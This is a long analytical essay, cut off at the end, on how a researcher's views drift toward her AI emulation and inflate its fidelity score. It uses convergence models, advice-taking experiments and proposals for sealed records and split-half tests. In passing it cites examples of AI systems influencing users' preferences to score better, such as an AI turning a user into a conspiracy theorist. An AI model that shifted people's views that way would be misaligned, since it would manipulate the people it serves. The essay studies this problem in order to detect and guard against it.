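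GPT-4's labels averaged 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both calculations. The open model Llama 3.1 similarly rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen its suggestions. Only 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested were the majority choice in the unaided group, compared with 81% to 87% in the assisted groups, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions. People were influenced even when told that the suggestions came from an AI.

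The rise varied widely between labels. GPT-4's score stayed at 0.81 on talk about life after the pandemic, but rose from 0.20 to 0.76 on health education by community organisations. Low scores have more room to rise, so the inflation can hide a model's worst faults most thoroughly.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the result, since people with suggestions took no less time than people without and did no worse on questions that checked whether they understood the task. They may even have labelled better, because a suggestion can help a tired reader notice a theme they had missed. The unaided annotators' labels were also an imperfect standard, as they did not agree with each other very well. But even a good suggestion makes the labels a worse reference for an emulation if the original person would not have thought of it alone.

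There are two reasons not to expect an emulation's score to rise by 0.32. First, the crowdworkers had no stake in these conversations and no settled views about the labels, and Schroeder and colleagues say that experts might be less easily led. Second, the suggestions were on the screen while people chose, so the experiment is a fair model of a researcher who marks whether she would sign an answer in front of her, but a poor one of a researcher who writes a fresh answer a month later. No participant went through repeated rounds or worked again without the suggestions.

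### Incorporation bias

Medical researchers call this problem incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) explains that it arises when the test under study helps to form the reference used to judge it, which makes the test seem more accurate than it is. The paper's example is a study of scans for detecting a faulty shunt, a tube that drains fluid from around the brain. The study treated a surgeon's decision to operate as proof that the shunt had failed. But the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding, so a misleading scan could have led to a decision that then seemed to confirm it.

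The usual remedy is to keep the human's judgement separate from the AI's output. Oettl, Zsidai and colleagues (2026), in *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, ask orthopaedic AI researchers to report whether the people who interpreted the reference standard knew the AI's output. That is the right question for a single X-ray, but it isn't enough for an original, because people's answers can drift even when they answer before seeing the AI's output, as they did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces.

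The score can't be corrected afterwards either. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation*, a review of studies in traditional Chinese medicine, encounters incorporation bias because the reference diagnosis may itself depend on how the tongue looks. The review concludes that this may inflate accuracy by an unknown amount, and that no statistical adjustment can restore independence.

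A biased reference may rank two emulations in the wrong order. In simulations from *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference usually distorted the measured difference between two tests only a little, but the distortion was strong when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not. A developer would create that situation by comparing an emulation the researcher has reviewed for a year with a newly built one. She has absorbed mistakes from the old emulation and none from the new one, so the new one could score lower even if it is closer to her baseline.

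### If only the original moves

A small model shows how the effect builds up over many rounds. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate.

Suppose one of the researcher's traits, such as how much data she wants before she trusts a result, can be placed on a line. Her position is x and the emulation's is e. She starts at her baseline, x₀ = 0, and the emulation starts at e₀ = 10, so it asks for far too much data. The measured gap is e − x, and a smaller gap means a higher fidelity score.

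First suppose that nobody retrains the emulation. In each round, the researcher absorbs a share a of the gap that remains:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + a(e − xₙ)

Each round therefore leaves 1 − a of the previous gap, so after n rounds the gap is (1 − a)ⁿ times the first one. If she absorbs 5% of the gap each round, a gap of 10 shrinks to 9.5 after one round, 6.0 after ten and about 3.6 after twenty. The emulation has not moved, so its distance from her baseline is still 10.

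A colleague who plotted the gap would see a smooth curve that falls quickly and then flattens. Systems that are really learning often produce such curves, so the shape would not make anyone suspicious. The colleague might notice that nobody had updated the emulation, but retraining it would remove that clue.

### If the emulation is retrained as well

Now suppose that a developer retrains the emulation after every round on the researcher's latest answers, and that this closes a share b of the gap from the other side:

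xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + a(eₙ − xₙ)

eₙ₊₁ = eₙ − b(eₙ − xₙ)

Multiply the first equation by b and the second by a, then add them. The terms containing the gap cancel, which leaves

b·xₙ₊₁ + a·eₙ₊₁ = b·xₙ + a·eₙ

So the quantity bx + ae never changes, however many rounds there are. Meanwhile the gap shrinks by the factor 1 − a − b each round, and the two positions come together. Where they meet, x and e are equal, so the meeting point must be

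(b·x₀ + a·e₀) / (a + b)

Suppose the researcher starts at 0 and the emulation at 10. If each round moves the researcher 5% of the gap toward the emulation, and retraining moves the emulation 20% of the gap toward the researcher, they converge at (0.20 × 0 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.25 = 2. The measured error is then zero, but a fifth of the emulation's original error remains. Because the baseline is 0, the emulation's position in the table is also its true error.

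| Rounds completed | Original | Emulation | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.03 |

After ten rounds, the measured gap has fallen by 94% and the true error by 75%. Most of the improvement is real, which makes the rest harder to spot. And once the two have met, further rounds do nothing, because there is no disagreement left for either of them to learn from. (A real score would not reach perfection, since people sometimes contradict their own earlier answers.)

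The remaining error depends on the ratio of the two rates. If retraining closed 45% of the gap each round, the researcher and the emulation would meet at 1, and if it closed only 5%, they would meet at 5. Fast retraining helps because the researcher has less time to absorb a mistake before it disappears. The order of events hardly matters. If the developer retrained the emulation on answers the researcher wrote after that round's reading, the meeting point would be 2.08 instead of 2.

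We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the improvement is real. In this example, the gap shrinks by a quarter each round because a and b add up to 0.25. It would shrink at the same rate if only retraining closed it, or if only the researcher moved. The emulation's final error would be 0 in the first case and 10 in the second. Telling these cases apart requires a record of where she started.

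In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind use nearly the same pair of equations for people and their personal AI assistants. The assistant's picture of its user moves towards the user at one rate, and the user's values move towards that picture at another. They add a changing environment that the user also learns from. In their model, people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so a pair can fall into a "trust trap" in which the two agree closely while both drift away from the environment.

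Tomašev and colleagues' analysis also shows that agreement between user and assistant is weak evidence of how much the assistant influences the user. When the environment changes at a steady speed, the gap between the two settles at a size set by that speed and by how fast the assistant learns, regardless of the assistant's influence. The influence does affect how far the user lags behind the environment. At the paper's default rates, the formula gives a lag twice as large as it would be without the influence. They chose these rates and did not measure them in people.

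### How much she might absorb

No one has measured *a* for a researcher and her emulation. The closest measurements come from experiments on advice, in which people make an estimate, see somebody else's and then revise their own. Psychologists calculate the weight of advice by dividing how far a person's estimate moves by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice, 1 if they adopt it completely, and typically about 0.3 (*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*).

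*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled data from 17,296 people and found that how far people move towards advice depends on how good the adviser seems. They moved 32% of the way towards advice that seemed poor, 37% when they had no indication of its quality and 48% when it seemed good. People treat AI advice similarly. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), they moved 41% of the way towards a personal AI's recommendation and 44% of the way towards a human expert's.

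These figures are much too high to use for *a* because they measure how far people revise a single estimate immediately, with the advice in front of them. Absorption has to last until the next round and affect answers to different questions. If about a seventh of a typical 37% shift did both, *a* would be close to 0.05, but nobody knows the actual fraction.

The experiment with faces gives another rough figure. Over 300 trials, people's first answers moved about three-quarters of the way towards the network's, or between 4% and 5% of the remaining gap for every ten trials. A round of review might contain ten of the emulation's answers. The match with the invented 5% is a coincidence, and half-second judgements of strangers' faces are very unlike research decisions, but the experiment shows that a rate of this size is possible.

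The same pair of researchers also give a reason to doubt that absorption becomes complete. In their longer experiment with moving dots, people's bias averaged only a fifth of the algorithm's. The equations allow for partial absorption if the researcher also drifts back towards her baseline between rounds, because she forgets what she read or returns to old habits. Suppose she absorbs 5% of the gap in each round and also loses a fifth of what she has absorbed so far. If the emulation stays at 10, she moves to 2 and stops, and the measured gap settles at 8. The score is still too high, but it levels off short of perfect.

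The researcher's drift back towards her baseline matters even more with retraining. She and the emulation stayed at 2 only because nothing pulled either of them away. If something keeps pulling her back, the emulation follows her, and both eventually return to 0. If each round she loses a fifth of what she has absorbed, the remaining error halves about every five rounds. If she loses only 1%, the error takes about 87 rounds to halve, which is more than a year and a half of weekly reviews. For nearly all of that time, the measured gap would be about 4% of the emulation's true error.

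### Errors that the original notices

The model so far treats all mistakes alike, although a researcher will reject some of them every time. A single average can hide this. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites a warning by Soll and Larrick that an average weight of 0.3 can come from people ignoring advice in some cases and adopting it entirely in others, rather than moving 30% of the way toward it each time.

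Suppose the researcher notices half of her emulation's mistakes and absorbs none of them, but absorbs 10% of the others in each round. Her average rate is still 5%. If nobody retrains the emulation, the average gap after twenty rounds is 5.6, instead of the 3.6 she would reach by absorbing every mistake at 5%, because the mistakes she notices never shrink. The score is less inflated and can never become perfect.

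Retraining removes the mistakes that the researcher notices and corrects. A mistake she doesn't notice gets no correction, so retraining only on her corrections will not remove it at all. Retraining on her own answers will not fully remove it if she sometimes makes the same mistake in them. Careful review therefore improves the emulation but makes the score a worse guide to its remaining errors, because those are the ones she is most likely to share.

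How well people reject errors depends on whether they can see the consequences. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) tested this with knapsack puzzles, in which people choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. Some of the 1,408 participants saw a solution from one of six models. The worst model's solutions achieved 72% of the best possible value, but people who saw them achieved 89%, close to the 91% achieved by people who saw no suggestions. Sühr and colleagues estimate that a model repeatedly retrained on such answers would settle at around 92%, better than people alone.

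That result is encouraging, but the screen showed participants the value of their own solution next to the model's, so they could see that a suggestion was poor without having to judge it. Sühr and colleagues also approximated the repeated retraining from a single round of experiments. Their theory also covers cases where the right answer is unavailable, such as a hospital that cannot learn the true diagnosis and so trains and grades its model on what doctors conclude after using it. The model and the doctors can then settle into agreement at a low level of accuracy, and the hospital cannot tell this from agreement at a high one. A researcher asked whether an experiment is worth running likewise has no displayed score to check the answer against.

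Disapproving of advice does not reliably stop people from following it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on investment decisions, people who began further from an AI's ranking thought its advice less right, yet moved further towards that ranking. The correlation between starting distance and movement was 0.40. This may be partly arithmetic, since people who start further away have further to go, as the equations above also predict. The result still suggests that a researcher who finds an answer rather wrong may still end up nearer to it than she started.

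### If the original reacts against the emulation

An original might also move away from her emulation, much as podcast speakers seem to have dropped "delve" once it became notorious.

In the equations, a is then negative. If the emulation stays fixed and the gap grows by 5% each round, the gap goes from 10 to about 26.5 after twenty rounds, and a developer would conclude that a stable emulation was getting worse. If retraining closes 20% of the gap each round, she and the emulation still meet, but at −3.3, on the far side of her baseline. The emulation that once asked for too much data now asks for too little, because it has followed her there. On the way there, around the ninth round, it matches her baseline exactly, but the measured gap is still about 2.5. If she moves away faster than retraining closes the gap, they never meet.

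People seem not to react against advice on facts very often. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, 97% of 792 final estimates lay between the person's first estimate and the advice. But people have little reason to be contrary about facts. Style and taste are closer to a person's identity, and there is some evidence that people resist an AI's phrasing.

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24, with different proportions of AI agents, play a game for 40 rounds. In each round, the players paired up at random, described the same abstract shape and then saw their partner's description. Afterwards, the human players looked at some of their exchanges again, guessed whether each partner had been an AI, and rated how willing they were to adopt the partner's description. They were generally less willing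 if they thought the partner was an AI.

This is reluctance to adopt, which makes *a* smaller, rather than movement in the opposite direction, which would make *a* negative. The reluctance also weakened with exposure. When three-quarters of the players were AI agents, people became more willing to adopt descriptions they attributed to an AI, although only six people played in that condition. Blind review would remove the cue that the reluctance depends on, so it might both reduce reaction against the emulation and increase absorption.

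Absorption and reaction could also cancel out in an average fidelity score. If a researcher adopts her emulation's way of choosing experiments but reacts against its tone, the first change would raise the score and the second would lower it, so the average might stay almost the same.

### Wording and judgement at different speeds

A fidelity score usually combines several traits, and the researcher may absorb each at a different rate. Suppose the emulation starts 10 points away from her in both wording and judgement, and in each round she absorbs 10% of the remaining gap in wording but only 2% of the remaining gap in judgement. Without retraining, the wording gap falls to 1.2 after twenty rounds and the judgement gap to 6.7. A score that weighted them equally would show a gap of about 4. Most of the apparent improvement would come from wording, and a score based on shared words would exaggerate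 the improvement further.

The game with abstract shapes suggests that people's wording tends to change before their ideas do. When a third of the players were AI agents, the agents contributed about 61% of the words the group settled on, but had less influence on the ideas, such as whether to describe the shape as a rabbit or as a set of triangles. Once agents made up half of the group or more, their influence on ideas exceeded their influence on words. However, Chen and colleagues' players were trying to match each other and faced many agents that all talked alike, whereas a researcher faces one emulation and has no reason to defer to it.

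Decisions may move the least. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, let people discuss a real donation with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. Participants found the chatbot more convincing and more trustworthy than the human adviser, but the three groups made similar donations. So *a* could be close to zero for choices with consequences. But the comparison would miss shifts in opposite directions that cancel out, and a person's generosity may be more settled than their view about which experiment to run next.

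Slow absorption of judgement can still be harmful, because retraining may also be slow to correct judgement, and the error that remains depends on the absorption rate a relative to the correction rate b. When Gu and colleagues trained a small model on researchers' papers, its wording came closer to theirs while its grasp of their premises got slightly worse. Suppose that each round of retraining closes 20% of the wording gap but only 2% of the judgement gap. With the absorption rates above, a third of the original wording error survives, and half of the original judgement error does.

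### Training on what the original approves

In the equations, the developer retrains the emulation on answers that the researcher wrote. Some plans, including Branwen's, also use answers that the emulation wrote and the researcher endorsed. This changes the calculation, because selecting among a model's outputs can exaggerate a preference instead of averaging it.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) analysed such a loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. The model generates candidates, a user picks the ones they like, the developer retrains the model on the picks, and the user's taste drifts towards whatever the model now produces. Wei and colleagues proved that if the model trains only on these picks, a kind of output with a large enough early advantage eventually crowds out all the others, and the user's taste settles on it too. Which kind wins depends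 on where the model and the user's taste started.

One experiment paired an image generator with a simulated user. When the user initially preferred aeroplanes, their share of the images rose from about 10% to over 95% in twenty rounds. When the user initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. Similarly, a researcher who slightly favours larger datasets could end up with an emulation that recommends nothing else, and her own views could move in that direction too. The equations with averaging can't produce this outcome, because they always leave her and the emulation somewhere between their starting points unless she reacts against the emulation.

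Wei and colleagues also proved that mixing in enough data from a fixed source gives the loop a single outcome, whatever the starting point. When 90% of each training batch came from the original photographs, the mix of images stayed roughly even for both simulated users. For an emulation, the obvious fixed source is what the researcher wrote before the emulation existed. But the photographs covered every kind of image the generator was supposed to produce, while a researcher's old papers contain little about questions she had not yet considered.

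## When has the original learned something, and when has the reference been lost?

A researcher whose views move towards her emulation's may be learning from it. People want emulated researchers because they hope for ideas the originals haven't had time to think of. If she read a hundred of its answers and never changed her mind, either the answers contained nothing new or she wasn't taking them seriously, and either way the project would have failed. The nurse practitioner's colleagues thought that what she picked up from the kidney model was good for her patients, and the students who had used AI explained their topic more clearly a week later.

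The researcher also has authority over her own views. If she says she now wants more data before she trusts a result, it would be absurd for a colleague to reply that she doesn't really think so because she thought otherwise in March. On this view, an emulation that agrees with her is faithful to her, however the agreement came about. Holding her to her old opinions would insult her and make the emulation obsolete.

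Even when a researcher has learned something from her emulation, its fidelity score can be wrong. Her agreement with the emulation doesn't show that it has become better at imitating her, just as a pupil's agreement with her teacher doesn't show that the teacher has become better at imitating the pupil. The researcher is the authority on what she thinks now, but not on what she thought two years ago or what she would think now if she had never read the emulation's work, and a fidelity score may depend on either.

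### Three versions of the researcher

A similar problem arises for any AI system that tries to satisfy a person whose preferences change, partly because of the system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order some. They compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count. Three rules use versions of a person that can also serve as references for an emulation: the person at the start, at the end, and as they would have developed without the system.

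Suppose again that a number measures how much data the researcher wants before she trusts a result. She was at 0 when a developer copied her. The emulation is at 10, and nobody has retrained it. She is now at 5. New papers about unreliable results would have moved her to 2 anyway, and reading the emulation's answers moved her the other 3.

| Reference | Her position | Gap from the emulation | What the gap helps to decide |
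|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher at the date of copying | 0 | 10 | How well the developer copied her |
| The researcher today | 5 | 5 | Whether she can let it act in her name |
| The researcher today, had there been no emulation | 2 | 8 | Whether it predicts how she thinks |

The researcher as she was when copied is a fixed reference, so she is the right one for comparing this year's version of the emulation with last year's, but she is a bad guide to what the emulation should become. Carroll and colleagues show that serving someone's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns what a user wants at the outset and then keeps encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. Similarly, if a developer always scored an emulation against the researcher's answers from 2026, it would lose points for keeping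 up with the field.

The researcher as she is today is the right reference for whether the emulation can comment on a student's plan on her behalf, since she will be responsible for the comments. But the emulation can do better against this reference by influencing her. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but an AI shows him some and he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants more, so the AI has done well by his new standards.

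To cite the researcher's fresh answers as evidence that the emulation predicts her, a developer needs the third reference, which is the researcher as she would be without the emulation's influence. She can still change her mind for any other reason. Carroll and colleagues define influence similarly, by comparing how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. They object that a system serving this version of a person gives up on helping the person improve. That objection matters less for a fidelity score, because an emulation that has a good idea she would never have had deserves credit for the idea but not for imitating her. However, nobody can interview this version of the researcher.

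Carroll and colleagues find flaws in all eight of their rules and suspect that no rule is right for every case. A developer who only has to report a score has an easier task, because they can report the gap from more than one reference, as long as they label each gap with its reference.

### A valid proof and a fluent argument

Suppose the emulation gives a valid proof that no monitor of a certain kind can catch every deceptive model. The researcher had not thought of this. She checks each line, looks for a counterexample, finds none and accepts the claim. Now suppose the emulation instead offers a fluent page resting on two loose analogies, and she accepts the claim because it reads well. She has learned something in the first case and may have been misled in the second. Either way, her next answer on the subject will match the emulation's, but the match won't be evidence that the emulation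 predicted her view, because she got the view from the emulation.

In the first case, her agreement is still better evidence that the claim is true. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks when an outsider should become more confident because a second expert agrees with a first. He answers that the second expert must be more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's blind follower fails this condition. So does someone who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, if the rate is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

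The second expert can meet the condition by reaching the belief by a separate route, or by testing the first expert's reasons against objections that the first expert never considered. A researcher who checks a proof is doing the second. But if her emulation's fluent writing would have persuaded her just as easily of something false, she is a non-discriminating reflector of it on that question.

In an example from Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, Chad copies Beth's answer to a yes-or-no question on a logic exam. If Beth is right five times in six, her answer alone justifies 83% confidence, and a blind copy doesn't raise that. If Chad checks what he copied and catches half of her mistakes, their agreement justifies 91%. If he had worked alone and was as reliable as she is, it would justify 96%. Critical checking therefore recovers only part of the value of a separate opinion.

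The philosopher Lackey argued that an opinion can depend on someone else's and still add support, as long as the person adopts it critically. Barnett accepts this only if the checking might change the answer. If Chad always keeps the answer he copied, his checking adds nothing. Occasional disagreement isn't enough either. Suppose Chad rolls a die and contradicts Beth whenever he gets a six. They will disagree a sixth of the time, but anyone who knows her answer learns nothing about the question from his. A researcher who rejects one in six of her emulation's answers may therefore be no more independent than one who accepts them all, depending on whether she rejects the bad ones.

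Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle that dependent opinions add nothing is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. But they disagree about whether agreement supports a claim. Even if Coady is right, the researcher's agreement is not evidence of what she would have thought on her own.

An emulation's faithfulness also makes its agreement with the researcher weaker evidence that they are right, even when neither has influenced the other. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell the sex of a chicken by the same rule, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody ever misapplies. Their unanimous verdict is no better evidence than one person's, because anyone who knew the rule could have predicted that they would agree. A perfect emulation would share the researcher's blind spots as well as her insights,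 so the better the emulation, the less her second opinion adds about whether its conclusions are true. Her special contribution is to show whether she would have reached the same conclusions, and she can no longer do that for a conclusion she learned from the emulation.

Asking a researcher whether she has really learned something won't settle the matter. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations between people and AI assistants, gives criteria for distinguishing genuine moral learning from distorted judgement. A changed view counts as learning if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents their values. These criteria are sensible for judging whether an AI has harmed someone, but they are less useful for a fidelity score, because a researcher who had absorbed her emulation's taste in experiments would probably also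 feel that it was her own.

The same criteria exempt cases where an AI helps someone articulate values they already held but had not fully examined. This complicates the use of old answers as a reference. Suppose the researcher wrote a hasty answer before the first round, then read the emulation's answer and concluded that it expressed what she had believed all along. Her old answer counts against the emulation, even though the emulation predicted her considered view better than that answer did. But she might be wrong about what she had believed, since people who wrote with a biased assistant misremembered their earlier opinions.

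Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter standard than how the person feels afterwards. They call a system's behaviour unambiguously desirable if every version of the person likes it at least as much as having the system do nothing. Showing the researcher a valid proof probably meets this standard, because she wanted to know the truth both before and after she saw it. Giving her a taste for larger datasets might not, if her earlier self would have called them a waste of money. In some of their examples, only doing nothing meets the standard.

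### How much people change anyway

To estimate what the researcher would think without the emulation, a scorer has to know how much her answers would have changed anyway. Some of that change is noise. Retest disagreement is how often people contradict their earlier answers when asked the same questions again. The most useful figures on it come from work on digital twins, which are AI models of individual survey respondents.

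In *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. Their answers matched only 79.5% of the time, although nobody had tried to change their minds.

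A participant's own consistency sets a realistic ceiling on a twin's accuracy, so Park and colleagues divide the twin's accuracy by that consistency. Twins built from both interviews and surveys at first scored 86%. In the newest version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, they match about 73% of people's answers, or roughly 92% of the rate at which people match their own answers.

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions. A few weeks later, the participants again answered 88 of them, which covered shopping decisions and classic experiments on biased reasoning. The participants' AI twins predicted their answers with 71.7% accuracy. This was about 87.7% of the accuracy with which the participants reproduced their own earlier answers, which was therefore about 82%.

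The 82% figure includes partial credit for near misses, so it isn't the share of answers that people repeated exactly. Someone who chooses 4 on a five-point scale and later chooses 5 scores 75% on that question. Random guessing scores 59%, and the twins covered only a little over half of the distance from there to the participants' own consistency, so the 87.7% figure overstates how well they did.

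A researcher may be more consistent than these respondents on questions she has argued about for years, and less consistent when choosing between two projects she likes equally. A test after two weeks also misses slower changes that come from a year of reading papers and running experiments.

Dividing an emulation's score by the person's own consistency works only if the emulation hasn't affected that consistency. Suppose an emulation matches 70 of a researcher's 100 answers, and she would repeat 80 of the 100 in a second session. Its adjusted score is 70 divided by 80, or 88%. If she reads its answers between sessions and switches to them on five questions where she would otherwise have repeated herself, she repeats only 75 answers. The adjusted score then rises to 70 divided by 75, or 93%.

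The distortion is worse if the scorer compares the emulation with her second set of answers, as Park and colleagues did, though their participants were not reviewing their twins. If the emulation would also have matched 70 of those answers without the five switches, the switches raise its matches to 75. It then scores 75 out of 75, which would mean that it imitates her as well as she repeats herself. A scorer can avoid this by measuring her retest disagreement before the first round.

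Digital twins don't seem good enough to serve as a second model that predicts how she would have developed without the emulation. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from the Twin-2K-500 data. The twins could reproduce the average effects, but provided little information about which people differed from the average. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tried other models on the same data and got accuracies of 68% to 72%, but on individual questions the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was mostly below 0.30. Such a model might predict how researchers in general will change their minds over a year, but it would predict one particular researcher's changes poorly.

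### Showing her half of the answers

The researcher's own answers can provide the comparison instead. Suppose she answers a long list of questions before reading any of the emulation's answers. Her colleague finds 56 questions on which she and the emulation disagree, randomly picks 28, and shows her the emulation's answers to only those as part of an ordinary review. Some weeks later, she answers all 56 again. She switches to the emulation's answer on 12 of the 28 questions she reviewed and on 5 of the other 28.

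She could have made the five switches on the withheld questions without any influence from the emulation. Some of her first answers were probably close calls. The colleague also chose questions on which she and the emulation disagreed, and these will include some where her first answer was unusual for her. When she returns to her usual view, she may match an emulation trained on her usual views. Without the withheld half, a scorer might attribute all 12 switches on the questions she saw to the emulation's influence. A scorer who ignored influence altogether might treat all 17 new matches as a sign that the emulation was better than it had first seemed.

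Chance decided which of the emulation's answers she saw, so her switching rate on the withheld questions shows roughly how often she would have switched without seeing them. That rate was 18%, compared with 43% on the questions where she saw the answers, a difference of 25 percentage points. About five of the 12 switches she made after seeing an answer would have happened anyway, and reading the answers caused about seven.

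With only 28 questions in each half, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 50 points. If reading the answers had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the emulation's favour about 4% of the time. Four times as many questions would halve the margin of error, and a colleague could collect them over several rounds. If the answers are written in prose, someone also has to decide what counts as a switch, and that person shouldn't know which of the emulation's answers the researcher saw.

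The test will underestimate the emulation's influence if the researcher learns a general rule from it. Suppose she notices that the emulation keeps asking for more data in the answers she sees, and she starts to do the same, including on the withheld questions. If she would have switched on only two of the withheld questions without the emulation, the rule produced the other three of her five switches there. Reading the emulation's work then accounts for ten of the 12 switches on the questions she saw, or 36 percentage points, but the test still gives 25. People do generalise in this way, as the experiment with tissue samples showed.

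A partial check is to compare how often she changes her answers now with how often she did when retested before the first round. If she used to change her answer on about two in 28 questions of this kind and now changes it on five, the emulation has probably influenced her answers to the withheld questions as well. But the numbers are small enough that the increase could be chance, and she could also have changed her mind for reasons unrelated to the emulation.

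The test also can't show whether she switched for good reasons. Seven valid proofs would produce the same 25 points as seven fluent but weak arguments. Carroll and colleagues notice something similar in their mathematical models, where changing the story behind an example but not its structure can make sinister influence look desirable.

Goldman's condition suggests also checking whether the researcher switched to the emulation's right answers more often than to its wrong ones. Suppose later experiments settle 20 of the questions whose answers she saw, and the emulation turns out to have been right on ten and wrong on ten. If she had switched to eight of the right answers and one of the wrong ones, she was telling good answers from bad, but if she had switched to five of each, she was not. A colleague can make this comparison only for questions that are eventually settled, which excludes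 those whose experiments nobody runs.

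## What could keep the reference independent?

The simplest safeguard is to have a researcher write down her answers before she reads anything by her emulation, and to have someone else store them unread for later comparison. Nothing she reads afterwards can change this sealed record. Her memory is no substitute, because people who had written with a biased assistant misremembered their earlier opinions as closer to the assistant's.

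The researcher's sealed answers have to be kept from both the developer and the researcher herself. If the developer trains the emulation on them, a match between its answers and hers may only show that it has memorised them. If the researcher rereads them, she may repeat them to be consistent, which would make her views look more stable than they are.

A sealed record shows only what a researcher thought on the day she wrote it, so a scorer also needs fresh answers from her to check whether the emulation still matches her views. Most of the other safeguards protect those answers.

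### Answering before reading

If a researcher answers each question before seeing her emulation's version, that version can't affect her answer to the same question. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people changed about a third of their answers when the network disagreed, but only 4% when they saw nobody else's answer. Answering first doesn't remove the influence of earlier questions, though. The first answers of people who saw the network's responses drifted towards those responses as the trials went on.

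Writing down an answer might also help someone resist a wrong one later. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), nine junior radiologists diagnosed newborns' brain scans alone, then again a month later with an AI system. With the system, they corrected 62 of the 68 cases they had first got wrong. In the 17 cases where a radiologist had been right alone and the system was wrong, nobody switched to the wrong diagnosis. However, everyone had diagnosed alone first, so the study can't show whether doing so protected them. Practising alone gave no protection in the experiments with tissue samples.

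### Warning her about errors

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tests whether a warning protects people's later judgement. It reuses their earlier tissue-sample task, in which the AI is always wrong about one kind of sample (a sixth of the total) and participants later work without the AI.

In the first experiment, each of 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, half of 198 people read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated this and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

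| Experiment | Information about errors | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In all three experiments, people who had read about the risk of error made roughly 40% to 60% fewer of the AI's mistakes after it was turned off. Individually, the experiments are less convincing. Only the second found a clear overall difference between warned and unwarned people. In the first, the only clear difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group, and it appeared only in the second half of the phase with the AI. The "20% wrong" group did better than the "80% correct" group, but that difference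 could be due to chance.

In the third experiment, the warning hardly helped while the AI was on. Warned people made eight times as many errors as people who worked without the AI. After the AI was turned off, the unwarned group still did clearly worse than people who had never had its help, but the warned group's disadvantage could have been due to chance. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias that remained after the AI was gone. They are probably right, but the warned group's error rate was still 15%, more than double the 6% among people who had never had the AI's help, and the direct comparison between warned and unwarned people was inconclusive.

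Knowing how often an AI is wrong doesn't seem to be enough. The uninformed students in the first experiment estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either informed group, and still made the most mistakes.

One likely reason warnings helped here, after failing for opinions about the death penalty and fracking, is that a warned person can check a tissue sample by looking at it more closely. Someone who learns that an assistant is biased about the death penalty has nothing comparable to examine. The results for half-and-half samples, which have no right answer, fit this explanation. Warned people classified them the AI's way slightly less often than unwarned people (45% against 54% in the first experiment, 59% against 66% in the second), but neither difference was clear. In the third experiment, both groups that had used the AI classified these samples its way more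 often than the group that hadn't.

So a warning should help a researcher much more when she is checking a calculation than when she is deciding whether an experiment is worth running. It may also make her too suspicious. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which a warning about bias made people trust a fair model less. If she starts rejecting good answers, the fidelity score will fall even though the emulation is no worse.

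### Limiting how much she reads

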